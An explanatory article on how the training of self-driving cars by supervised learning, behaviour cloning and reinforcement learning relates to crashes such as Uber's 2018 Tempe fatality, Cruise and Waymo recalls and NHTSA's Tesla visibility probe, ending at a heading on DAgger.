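# How training methods shape the behaviour and safety failures of self-driving cars

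## How self-driving systems are built and trained

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates using data from cameras and other sensors. Research prototypes go back to the 1980s, but paid rides with nobody behind the wheel are recent. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, completed 1,528,823 such rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far, according to state figures reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The software in such a car consists largely of neural networks. Engineers choose examples, or a scoring rule for practice drives, rather than writing out a network's behaviour as instructions. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until the output scores well. Two cars with the same sensors can therefore drive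 and crash differently on the same streets because their developers scored different things.

The term "self-driving" is used both for systems that assist a human driver and for systems that drive the car themselves, which engineers and the law treat separately. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines levels of automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the human must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback within a defined area and set of conditions, and Level 5 removes those limits. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), sold to car owners, is Level 2 driver assistance despite its name. Tesla also runs driverless taxis. In November 2026 it opened public rides in Dallas in the Cybercab,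 a car with no steering wheel or pedals (Teslarati: *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026). Its San Francisco Bay Area service still ran under human supervision that month, according to the Hindi daily Amar Ujala (2026).

Human supervision makes the software's failures harder to study. A supervising driver catches many of the software's mistakes before they become crashes, and most of those mistakes leave no public record. When a supervised car does crash, the software, an inattentive driver, or both may be to blame.

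### Perception, prediction and planning

A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 miles per hour. Fifty metres ahead, a woman with a pushchair stands at the kerb, half hidden by a parked van. The car will reach her in a little under four seconds.

In the older and still common design, separate modules handle the driving task in sequence. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists them as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras capture images, lidar (a scanner that times laser pulses) measures the three-dimensional shape of the street, and radar measures speeds. Perception turns this data into a short list of objects, such as a crossing, a parked van, and a stationary box labelled "pedestrian" at a certain position. Prediction estimates what the pedestrian will do, say a 70% chance that she steps out within three seconds and a 30% chance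 that she waits. Planning then chooses the car's path and speed, in this case slowing now and stopping before the line. Control converts the plan into brake pressure.

Engineers like this arrangement because they can inspect every hand-over. If the car fails to stop, they can check whether the box was missing, the forecast was wrong or the plan was bad. The drawback is that information gets lost between stages. A detector typically outputs only a box and a class label, so the planner can't use whether the woman is looking at the car or at her phone unless somebody designed a field for it. Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. If perception misses her behind the van, prediction doesn't forecast her path, and a planner that is working correctly drives on because its input shows an empty crossing.

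### End-to-end systems

An end-to-end system puts one trained model between the sensors and the driving output. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from sensor inputs, map information and the car's own state to a planned path. At the crossing, the model takes in the images and outputs a path that slows before the line, and no engineer has to specify a "pedestrian" box in between. During training, the error in the final path passes backwards through every layer of the model and adjusts even the earliest processing of the pixels, so the model can learn to use the woman's posture if that helps it produce the right path. This design also makes it harder to find out why a model failed to stop.

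ALVINN, an early end-to-end road-following system from 1989, fed a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarse laser image into a network with 29 hidden units, which output a steering direction (Kapse). Many current research systems fall between the modular and end-to-end designs. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a "modular end-to-end" family that keeps perception and prediction as intermediate outputs inside a single model and trains the whole model towards a shared objective. Rahmani and colleagues stress that "end-to-end" describes how much of the driving task a model covers, and that developers can train such a model by imitation, by reinforcement or by both.

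### What each training method scores

Supervised learning trains a model to reproduce the correct answer attached to each example. For perception, the examples are frames of sensor data and the answers are labels that identify objects such as pedestrians and vans. Human annotators produce accurate labels, but they are expensive. Automatic labelling with existing models is cheaper but, as Xu and colleagues note, introduces noise and misalignment. Prediction needs almost no extra labelling, because a driving log already records where a pedestrian went two seconds later. The training algorithm scores the gap between each output and the correct answer, but not what a car would do with that output. Unless engineers weight the examples by hand, missing a pedestrian two streets away can therefore count as much as missing one straight ahead. And if the labelling scheme has no category for some kind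 of object, learning to recognise it does not improve the model's score.

Behaviour cloning applies the same recipe to the driving itself. The data are driving logs, cut into pairs of what the car observed and what the human driver did, and training looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

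Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments and $i$ indexes them. $s_i$ is what the car observed at moment $i$ (images, its own speed, perhaps the route), and $a_i$ is the action the driver took, such as a steering angle or the path over the next few seconds. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ its parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ the probability it gives to the driver's action given $s_i$. The logarithm heavily penalises the policy for being confident in an action other than the driver's. If the driver braked for the woman and the policy gave braking a probability of 0.9, the term is about −0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is about −2.3. Rahmani and colleagues state the objective as a loss to minimise, which is equivalent for a fixed set of actions. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, developers often minimise the squared difference between the policy's value and the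 driver's.

The formula has no term for collisions, the law, or whether the driver was right. If drivers in the logs roll slowly through crossings while people wait, a policy scores best by doing the same. The formula scores only the action, not the reason for it, so a policy can get a perfect score by relying on a cue that merely accompanies braking (causal confusion). Every moment counts equally in the average, so a child running out from behind a van, which may take up three seconds in months of mostly uneventful recording, carries very little weight.

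Reinforcement learning dispenses with the recorded answer. The policy drives, nearly always in simulation, because early attempts crash and training can take millions of interactions. After each step a formula that engineers wrote returns a number, the reward, with points for progress, for instance, and a large penalty for a collision. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

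$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The index $t$ counts the time steps of a drive, $T$ is the last step, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ denotes the average over the many drives that could unfold when policy $\pi_\theta$ is in control, since traffic varies and the policy may choose actions partly at random. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, which affects how early the policy learns to respond to danger. With ten steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision five seconds away counts for about 61% of its full penalty. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts for about 0.5%, so the policy has almost no incentive to brake early for the woman at the kerb.

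Unlike behaviour cloning, this objective takes the consequences of the car's actions into account, but only those the engineers included in the reward. If the reward counts only collisions and progress, a car gets no penalty for speeding past a pushchair with thirty centimetres to spare. Reward design is therefore a subject in itself. Another weakness is that the training data come from a simulator, where pedestrians may not behave like real ones.

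From a survey of the literature, Xu and colleagues judge that imitation works best for training an initial policy and reinforcement learning for refining it. The large developers' disclosures about their own practice are broadly consistent with this.

### Distribution shift and the two kinds of test

All three methods run into distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the car meets in use. Some of the shift comes from the car's surroundings, such as a new city, snow or a road crew with unfamiliar signs, and some comes from the policy's own driving. For example, if a cloned policy drifts half a metre to the right, its training data has few examples of how to get back, because careful human drivers were seldom in that position. One error can then lead to the next, which is called compounding error.

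Whether a developer notices this drift depends on the test. An open-loop test takes a log of the approach to the crossing, has the model predict a path, and measures how far that path lies from the one the human drove. The recording then continues regardless of the model's output. Such tests need few resources and are repeatable, but they reward resemblance to the log. A model that stops earlier than the human did can score worse for being more careful, while a model that would slide off the road after ten seconds may score very well on each frame. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in simulation or on a street, and its actions change what the sensors receive next, so the developer can see it drift.

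In log replay, the tested car moves freely, but everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Suppose the recorded driver failed to yield to a pedestrian, and she waited. A better policy would stop for her, but the replayed pedestrian would keep waiting. Or if the tested car brakes sooner than the original did, a replayed van behind may drive into it, causing a crash that a real driver could have avoided. Waymo classes this kind of replay as "open-loop simulation", and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) judges it insufficient because the surrounding traffic does not react to the car.

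If the policy takes in raw images, a reactive simulation must also create the views a car would have after leaving the recorded route. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, trained a policy on simulated views made in two ways. One method warps recorded images to a new viewpoint, and the other uses a world model, a network that generates the next images in response to the car's actions. A companion post with the same title reports that the work shipped in version 0.10 of the company's openpilot. Waymo (2026) introduced a larger world model that can start from a real event and continue it with generated camera and lidar data.

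### What developers combine

No large developer has described a commercial system that uses only one of these methods. Goff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most self-driving systems still relied on hand-coded perception outputs and engineered driving rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a system that combines methods.

Waymo's central model combines a fast component, which fuses camera, lidar and radar data, with a slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Training signals pass through the whole model, but it also outputs objects and road layout explicitly so that other software can check them. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "students" that fit in the car to reproduce what the teachers do. The students therefore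 learn by imitation, but from a network instead of a human driver. Reinforcement learning in simulation adds training through rewards and penalties. On the road, a separate layer examines each path the model proposes and can block it. In its 2026 account, Waymo says this layer enforces physical limits and traffic law but also describes it as AI-based, so it is more than a list of hand-written rules.

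Waymo used to rely heavily on logs of human drivers, but it now has far more mileage from its own driverless cars. A policy trained only to copy its own logs would preserve the flaws in its driving. To avoid this, Waymo uses an automated critic to flag poor driving, then generates better alternatives for those moments and trains on them. The resulting behaviour therefore depends a good deal on the criteria the critic uses to identify poor driving.

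Tesla discloses less. According to Fortune (2025), it replaced hand-written driving commands with an end-to-end network during 2024, first for city streets and then, at the end of September, for highways. The release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Electrek reproduced, mention an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage of training". The same notes, in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, credit better handling of small animals to harder practice examples and added rewards, and better handling of complex traffic lights to difficult cases from Tesla's fleet. The word "stage" suggests that there are presumably others, probably including imitation of human drivers. The notes don't specify the rewards or how much of the training uses each method.

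Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models produce false output. His criticism of these rivals was an engineering argument, and he did not compare crash rates by training method. Waymo also trains its model end to end, but adds the explicit intermediate outputs and the separate check, so the companies differ less than their slogans suggest.

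### What outsiders can learn about a failure

When a commercial self-driving car fails, people outside the company have to rely on documents that were not written to explain its training. In the United States, a federal order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla had reported 14 from its Austin robotaxi service after about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek (2026) summarised a later report in which a Model Y hit a fixed object at 9 miles per hour with the system engaged and no reported injuries. Electrek added that a monthly crash count means little without the fleet's mileage.

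A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report telling NHTSA which vehicles have the defect, what it is, how the company found it and how it will be fixed. For driving software, the defect is usually a behaviour, such as entering a junction when the car should wait, and the fix is usually a software update. Investigation files add the agency's questions, lists of incidents and the company's replies, often with the confidential parts blacked out. The most detailed files can show, second by second, what the perception software produced before an impact.

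These sources seldom describe how the system was trained. A regulator has to decide whether the vehicle is unreasonably dangerous, and can do so from its behaviour. Companies also treat their data and rewards as trade secrets. The developer may not know which property of the training caused the failure, because engineers can add examples of the failed situation, retrain, confirm that the behaviour has gone and ship the update without finding out.

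Company statements need the most care. Fox Business reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* that Tesla had announced 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident, and "notable" was Tesla's own word. Tesla was more careful in *Article 39*, a page of evidence on its supervised system in Europe, where it warned that the comparisons are observational and not causal estimates. Waymo's 2025 technical account is unusually informative, although Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presented it as an effort to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. Waymo's account names the parts of the system but gives no reward weights or breakdown of the training data.

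Reports of an incident may not show which part of a self-driving system caused it. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, the Bulgarian daily СЕГА reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Three cars had driven into a construction zone, and a day later another had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The department's spokesman cited repeated entry into active work zones with workers and equipment present. Perception may have missed the cones, the training data may have held too few freeway work zones, the rewards may have put too much weight on keeping up with traffic, or the separate safety layer may have had no test for a closed lane. The department's statement is consistent with all of these explanations. Testing them would require retraining the system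 with one factor changed and running it through the same scenes again. Researchers can do this with their own models, but outsiders cannot do it with Waymo's.

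## Crashes in which the software misread what was ahead

The best-documented crash of a self-driving car happened at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, when a Volvo carrying an experimental driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained Uber's recordings of the drive. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses them to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash.

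### The Tempe crash, second by second

The car had a lidar on its roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault. The software combined their data and classed each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then used the class to predict how the object would move. It assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and generated possible paths from this goal and the object's tracking history (the places where the sensors had already located it). It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as standing still.

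| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None; speed 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane | None |
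| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Declares an emergency and withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

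Each time the software changed Herzberg's class, it erased her tracking history. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the sensors had been following her for more than a second, but the software had just relabelled her from "other" to "vehicle", so it had no record of her movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted longer, the software built up some history and assigned her the usual goal for that class, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to travel along the lane. She was walking steadily across the road, from the car's left to its right, but no forecast put her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car slowed by about 1 mph before then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

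The car had room to stop for much of this time. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, building up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The NTSB put the car 74 metres from impact at 3.9 seconds before the crash, and the recorded speeds imply that about 48 metres remained at 2.5 seconds. A correct forecast at either moment would have left enough room to stop, though only just enough at 2.5 seconds. At 1.2 seconds, about 22 metres remained.

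The software was also designed to withhold braking for one second when avoiding a collision required braking beyond Uber's limits, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it feared false alarms, which would have made the car brake violently and unnecessarily. If a crash was still unavoidable within the limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

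The operator was supposed to compensate for these failures. She had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

### What the classifier got wrong and what engineers had coded

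Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash. However, the classifier kept changing its label for her and never output "pedestrian".

The NTSB's account describes the classifier's outputs but not how it was trained. By 2018 such classifiers were usually neural networks trained on labelled objects, and the unstable output would be consistent with one. Such a network gives each class a score. A person walking beside a bicycle at night has features of several classes, and if the training data contain few such people, the scores may be so close that a small change in the lidar data changes which class scores highest. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Uber has been able to test it.

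The rest of the failure came from rules that engineers had written. Under these rules, the software dropped an object's history when its class changed, treated "other" objects as stationary, delayed emergency braking, and gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label itself to Herzberg crossing where there was no crosswalk. But according to its more detailed description of the design, the software could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction, provided it detected the person continuously and kept classifying them as a pedestrian. A steady and correct label might therefore have been enough to produce the right forecast, even under Uber's rules.

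Better rules might also have been enough, even with the same poor classifier. Several seconds of sideways movement are strong evidence that something is crossing the road, whatever it is. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That claim covers both identification and braking, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

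Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. The companies had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, the system avoided her 17 times and hit her at under 10 mph the other three.

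### A bus in San Francisco and a pickup in Phoenix

Uber's software discarded evidence of movement too readily. Five years later, software from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, relied on outdated evidence of movement.

On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus, at about 10 mph according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's sensors picked up both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. When the bus moved into the lane ahead, its rear section hid the front one. The bus soon slowed, but the software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car therefore braked too late, even though its sensors had a full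 view of the back of the bus slowing down.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and sent a corrected version to all its vehicles on 25 March. The recall covered 300 units. Cruise reported no other collision from the same fault and said that the new software would prevent a repeat. The form lists the cause only as "NR", meaning "not reported", and Cruise didn't disclose whether the faulty forecast came from a trained network or from a hand-written rule for tracking hidden objects. The quick repair weakly suggests that the company changed a rule, since two days is very little time to gather examples, retrain a network and check the result.

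The Phoenix crashes also involved two connected bodies, a tow truck and the pickup it was pulling. On 11 December 2023 the truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turning lane, with the pickup facing backwards and angled into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that both contacts happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, and that the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. The Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix* quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, who blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between truck and pickup.

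This recall form doesn't include a cause either, but training on driving logs is a likely one. In those logs, moving vehicles nearly always travel in the direction they face. A network that predicts a vehicle's path from the direction it faces will therefore be right almost always, so training does little to teach it the exceptions. A pickup that faces backwards, sits at an angle and moves with the truck in front is one such exception.

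Waymo installed new software in all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. It filed the recall report in February, after several discussions with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo (2024) explained that it filed the report to inform the public of the update.

Both prediction errors involved vehicles or sections that were coupled together, but they had little else in common. Cruise's software accounted for the parts of the bus moving together, but it applied this to a front section whose speed it no longer knew. Waymo's software apparently failed to predict how the pickup would move behind the truck. More recordings of articulated buses would probably not have helped Waymo's cars in Phoenix much.

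The Phoenix configuration may be exceptionally rare, as Waymo said, but its rarity offered less protection than that suggests because both Waymo cars had the same flaw. The pickup was a hazard to every Waymo car that came up behind it, whereas if a human driver misjudges a strange load, the next driver may not make the same mistake.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Cruise's sensors had a clear view of the back of the bus, but in glare, fog or dust a camera may not record a usable image of the road. On 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in such conditions. On 18 March 2026 the agency raised the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. The analysis could give the agency the basis for seeking a recall, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over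 ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026).

The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage. It records nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. Tesla's degradation detection system is meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The document doesn't make clear how many of these are among the nine.

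Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By the company's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had the cars been running it. That is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and it leaves six crashes that the update would not have changed. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also took up six more recent incidents. Its count may be too low. In the document that closed the first stage, NHTSA recorded that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. (The labels in question are tags on crash records, not training labels.)

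Critics blame Tesla's reliance on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and radar can measure the distance to a vehicle through fog or against a low sun. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argued that a camera-only car is "essentially blind" in such conditions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document entitled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on vision alone. The letter does not disclose the document's conclusions.

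On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated the problem of glare. The name suggests that the network uses the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. If the claim is correct, the sensor was already capturing the information and earlier software was discarding it. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars that have the capability. Even if it eliminates glare, it would not solve the problem of thick fog or dust, which can stop the light from a car ahead from reaching the lens.

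In the July letter, NHTSA also asks about training, which regulators seldom do. The letter names two versions of Tesla's warning software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each one, NHTSA requests the size of the datasets used to train and test it, the number of examples showing fog, glare or airborne dust, and ten randomly chosen training examples of every condition that triggers a warning. These are questions about a trained classifier, so the software that should detect conditions the main system can't handle also appears to depend on labelled examples of unusual conditions, and may be weak in the same conditions as the main system.

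NHTSA formally alleges that the warnings are defective because the system fails to detect degraded visibility and alert the driver appropriately. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency has asked why. It has also asked what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs that involved. Raising the threshold of any such detector reduces the false alarms that drivers learn to ignore, but it also makes the detector miss more real hazards. Uber's one-second delay came from the same concern about false alarms.

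The published evidence best supports the complaint about warnings, because investigators found missing and late alerts in the crashes. It is still unclear whether the cameras or the training are responsible for detection failures. When FSD fails to detect a car ahead, the car may not appear in the image, or it may be faintly visible but the network may not have learned to recognise it. NHTSA has requested the recorded video, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

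Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. The investigation was still open when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that a Tesla had driven into a closed section of a California freeway on 13 October and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this. There does not appear to have been a recall over the alleged visibility defect so far.

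### Why average accuracy hides rare failures

Developers usually summarise a classifier by the share of test objects it gets right. Suppose a test set contains a million labelled objects, and 100 of them are people pushing bicycles across a road. Two classifiers produce these results:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 999,900 ordinary objects | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors on 100 people pushing bicycles | 10 | 100 |
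| Overall accuracy | 98.999% | 99.090% |

Classifier B has higher overall accuracy, although it fails on every person pushing a bicycle. It misses 90 more people than the other classifier but makes 1,000 fewer errors on ordinary objects, perhaps distant parked cars. A developer who chose by overall accuracy would therefore install B.

The same arithmetic applies during training, where the people with bicycles make up one example in 10,000. Learning to recognise 90 of them improves accuracy by 0.009 percentage points, and outlining parked cars slightly more sharply can easily improve it by more.

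Reporting results for the rare group separately would expose the problem, but someone has to think of the group first. The samples are also small. If a classifier recognises all 100 people with bicycles in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Crash records can similarly hide a rare weakness. Between September 2016 and March 2018, leaving out the Tempe crash, NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car, most often from behind. The Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two, once when it hit a bent bollard and once when it hit a parked car after its operator swerved away from oncoming traffic. Nothing in those records would have led an engineer to check how the software handled a pedestrian crossing between junctions at night.

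### Whether more labelled data cures them

A natural reply is that a company that collects enough data will have many examples of even rare cases. Tesla made this argument in a public post, quoted in NHTSA's July letter, which said that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

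This is partly right. A test set ten times larger would contain about 1,000 people pushing bicycles instead of 100, and a training set of that size would give a large network far more to learn from. Engineers can also search the logs for such people, or give each one more weight in the average. This should work where the sensors recorded the object clearly and the labelling scheme has a suitable category, and it may be how Waymo fixed its forecast for towed vehicles.

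Mileage alone is a poor substitute for that search. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those drives Uber used for training, so the figure doesn't test the argument directly. It does show that a company can drive a road many times without its software being ready for someone who crosses it in an unusual way. Collecting more miles at random also leaves the proportions unchanged. At one example in 10,000, the people with bicycles still have almost no influence on the average error unless engineers deliberately give those examples more weight. To do that, engineers need to know what to look for, and before December 2023 few people would have thought to search for pickups towed backwards at an angle.

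Labels also cannot fix faults in the software's design or in the camera image. Uber's software deleted tracking history by design, and a larger dataset would not have restored it. When sun glare has washed a car out of an image, labelling the image "car" does not recover the missing detail. Such labels can still teach a warning system to recognise a washed-out image, so NHTSA's request for the number of glare examples is sensible. But that system can at most slow the car or alert the driver.

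New training can also damage what already worked. Cruise's bus problem began with a software release, and according to NHTSA, the term "regressions" appears frequently in Tesla's internal documents as a measure of performance. The agency has asked Tesla to define the term, which in software engineering normally means that a new version does worse at something the old one could do. Each time developers fix a rare case, they therefore have to recheck the earlier ones, and the list keeps growing. Common situations can cause problems too, and Waymo has since had to recall its software over stopped school buses.

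For its latest release, version 15, Tesla used a different kind of data. It trained the vision encoder, the part of the network that first processes the images, on millions of internet videos, according to release notes that Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduced in November. Tesla claims that this improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. Broad video training could well help a network with objects that a fleet rarely encounters. But the claimed figure is another average, and the notes don't break it down by condition. If glare and dust accounted for 2 in every 100 critical interventions before the update, the total could fall from 100 to 4 without any improvement in glare or dust.

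## ChauffeurNet and the drift of copied driving

Behaviour cloning tends to produce policies that can drive a car off the road even when it detects everything around it correctly. This happens because small errors compound, even in policies that predict a human driver's actions almost perfectly.

Pomerleau, the developer of ALVINN, anticipated this problem. By about 1990, his network could learn to steer a converted Chevy van in five minutes while a person drove it at about 4 mph. But he pointed out in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person who keeps to the centre of the road never shows the network how to get back there. His software therefore made 14 extra copies of each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van were out of position. For each copy, it changed the steering direction to one that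 would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. ALVINN went on to drive by itself at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile at a time.

### The compounding-error bound

Twenty years later, Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how much harm this kind of drift can do in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a drive consists of $T$ decisions, and at each one the car gets a penalty of 1 if it is somewhere it shouldn't be, such as outside its lane, and 0 otherwise. Let $e$ be the share of decisions on which the policy differs from the human, measured only in situations that came up while the human was driving. An open-loop test on held-out driving logs estimates $e$.

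A short version of the argument starts from the policy's first wrong action. Until then the policy has done exactly what the human would have done, so it has met only situations that human driving leads to. The chance that the first wrong action comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$, the policy's error rate at step $t$ of the human's drives. After that action, the car may be in a position that no recording covers, and the low error rate no longer applies. In the worst case the car never gets back, and it pays 1 for step $t$ and for every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ in all. Adding this up over the whole drive gives

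$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{*})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\;=\;T^{2}e$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the policy drives, and $J(\pi^{*})$ is the expected total cost when the human drives. The second inequality holds because $T-t+1$ is never larger than $T$. The final equality holds because the $e_t$ average $e$ and so sum to $Te$.

Suppose a policy makes 10 decisions a second for one minute, so $T = 600$, and differs from the human once in 10,000 decisions, so $e = 0.0001$. If the car recovered from every error by the next step, the expected number of wrong steps per drive would be $600 \times 0.0001 = 0.06$. In the worst case it is $600^2 \times 0.0001 = 36$, or 3.6 seconds of every minute. This requires all the errors to fall on the first decision, so that 6% of drives go wrong immediately and all 600 of their steps are wrong. If the errors are spread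 evenly over the minute and the car never recovers, the expected number is about 18, because the average error comes halfway through.

The bound is an upper limit, so a particular car may drift less. Some problems do reach a cost of order $T^2e$, so the bound can't be improved for imitation in general, but its derivation assumes that the car never recovers. On a wide, straight road, a policy may well steer back from half a metre off centre without having seen an example. Researchers have since cloned policies for simulated walking and for Atari games whose shortfall against the expert did not grow with the length of the task. The cost also counts bad steps, so 36 does not mean 36 crashes. And since a drive of $T$ steps can't cost more than $T$, the bound becomes uninformative on long drives, which in the example means after 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes.

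More data can help by lowering $e$, but because of the square, the policy needs an error rate a hundred times lower to drive ten times as far at the same worst-case cost.

### DAgger, and what it asks of drivers

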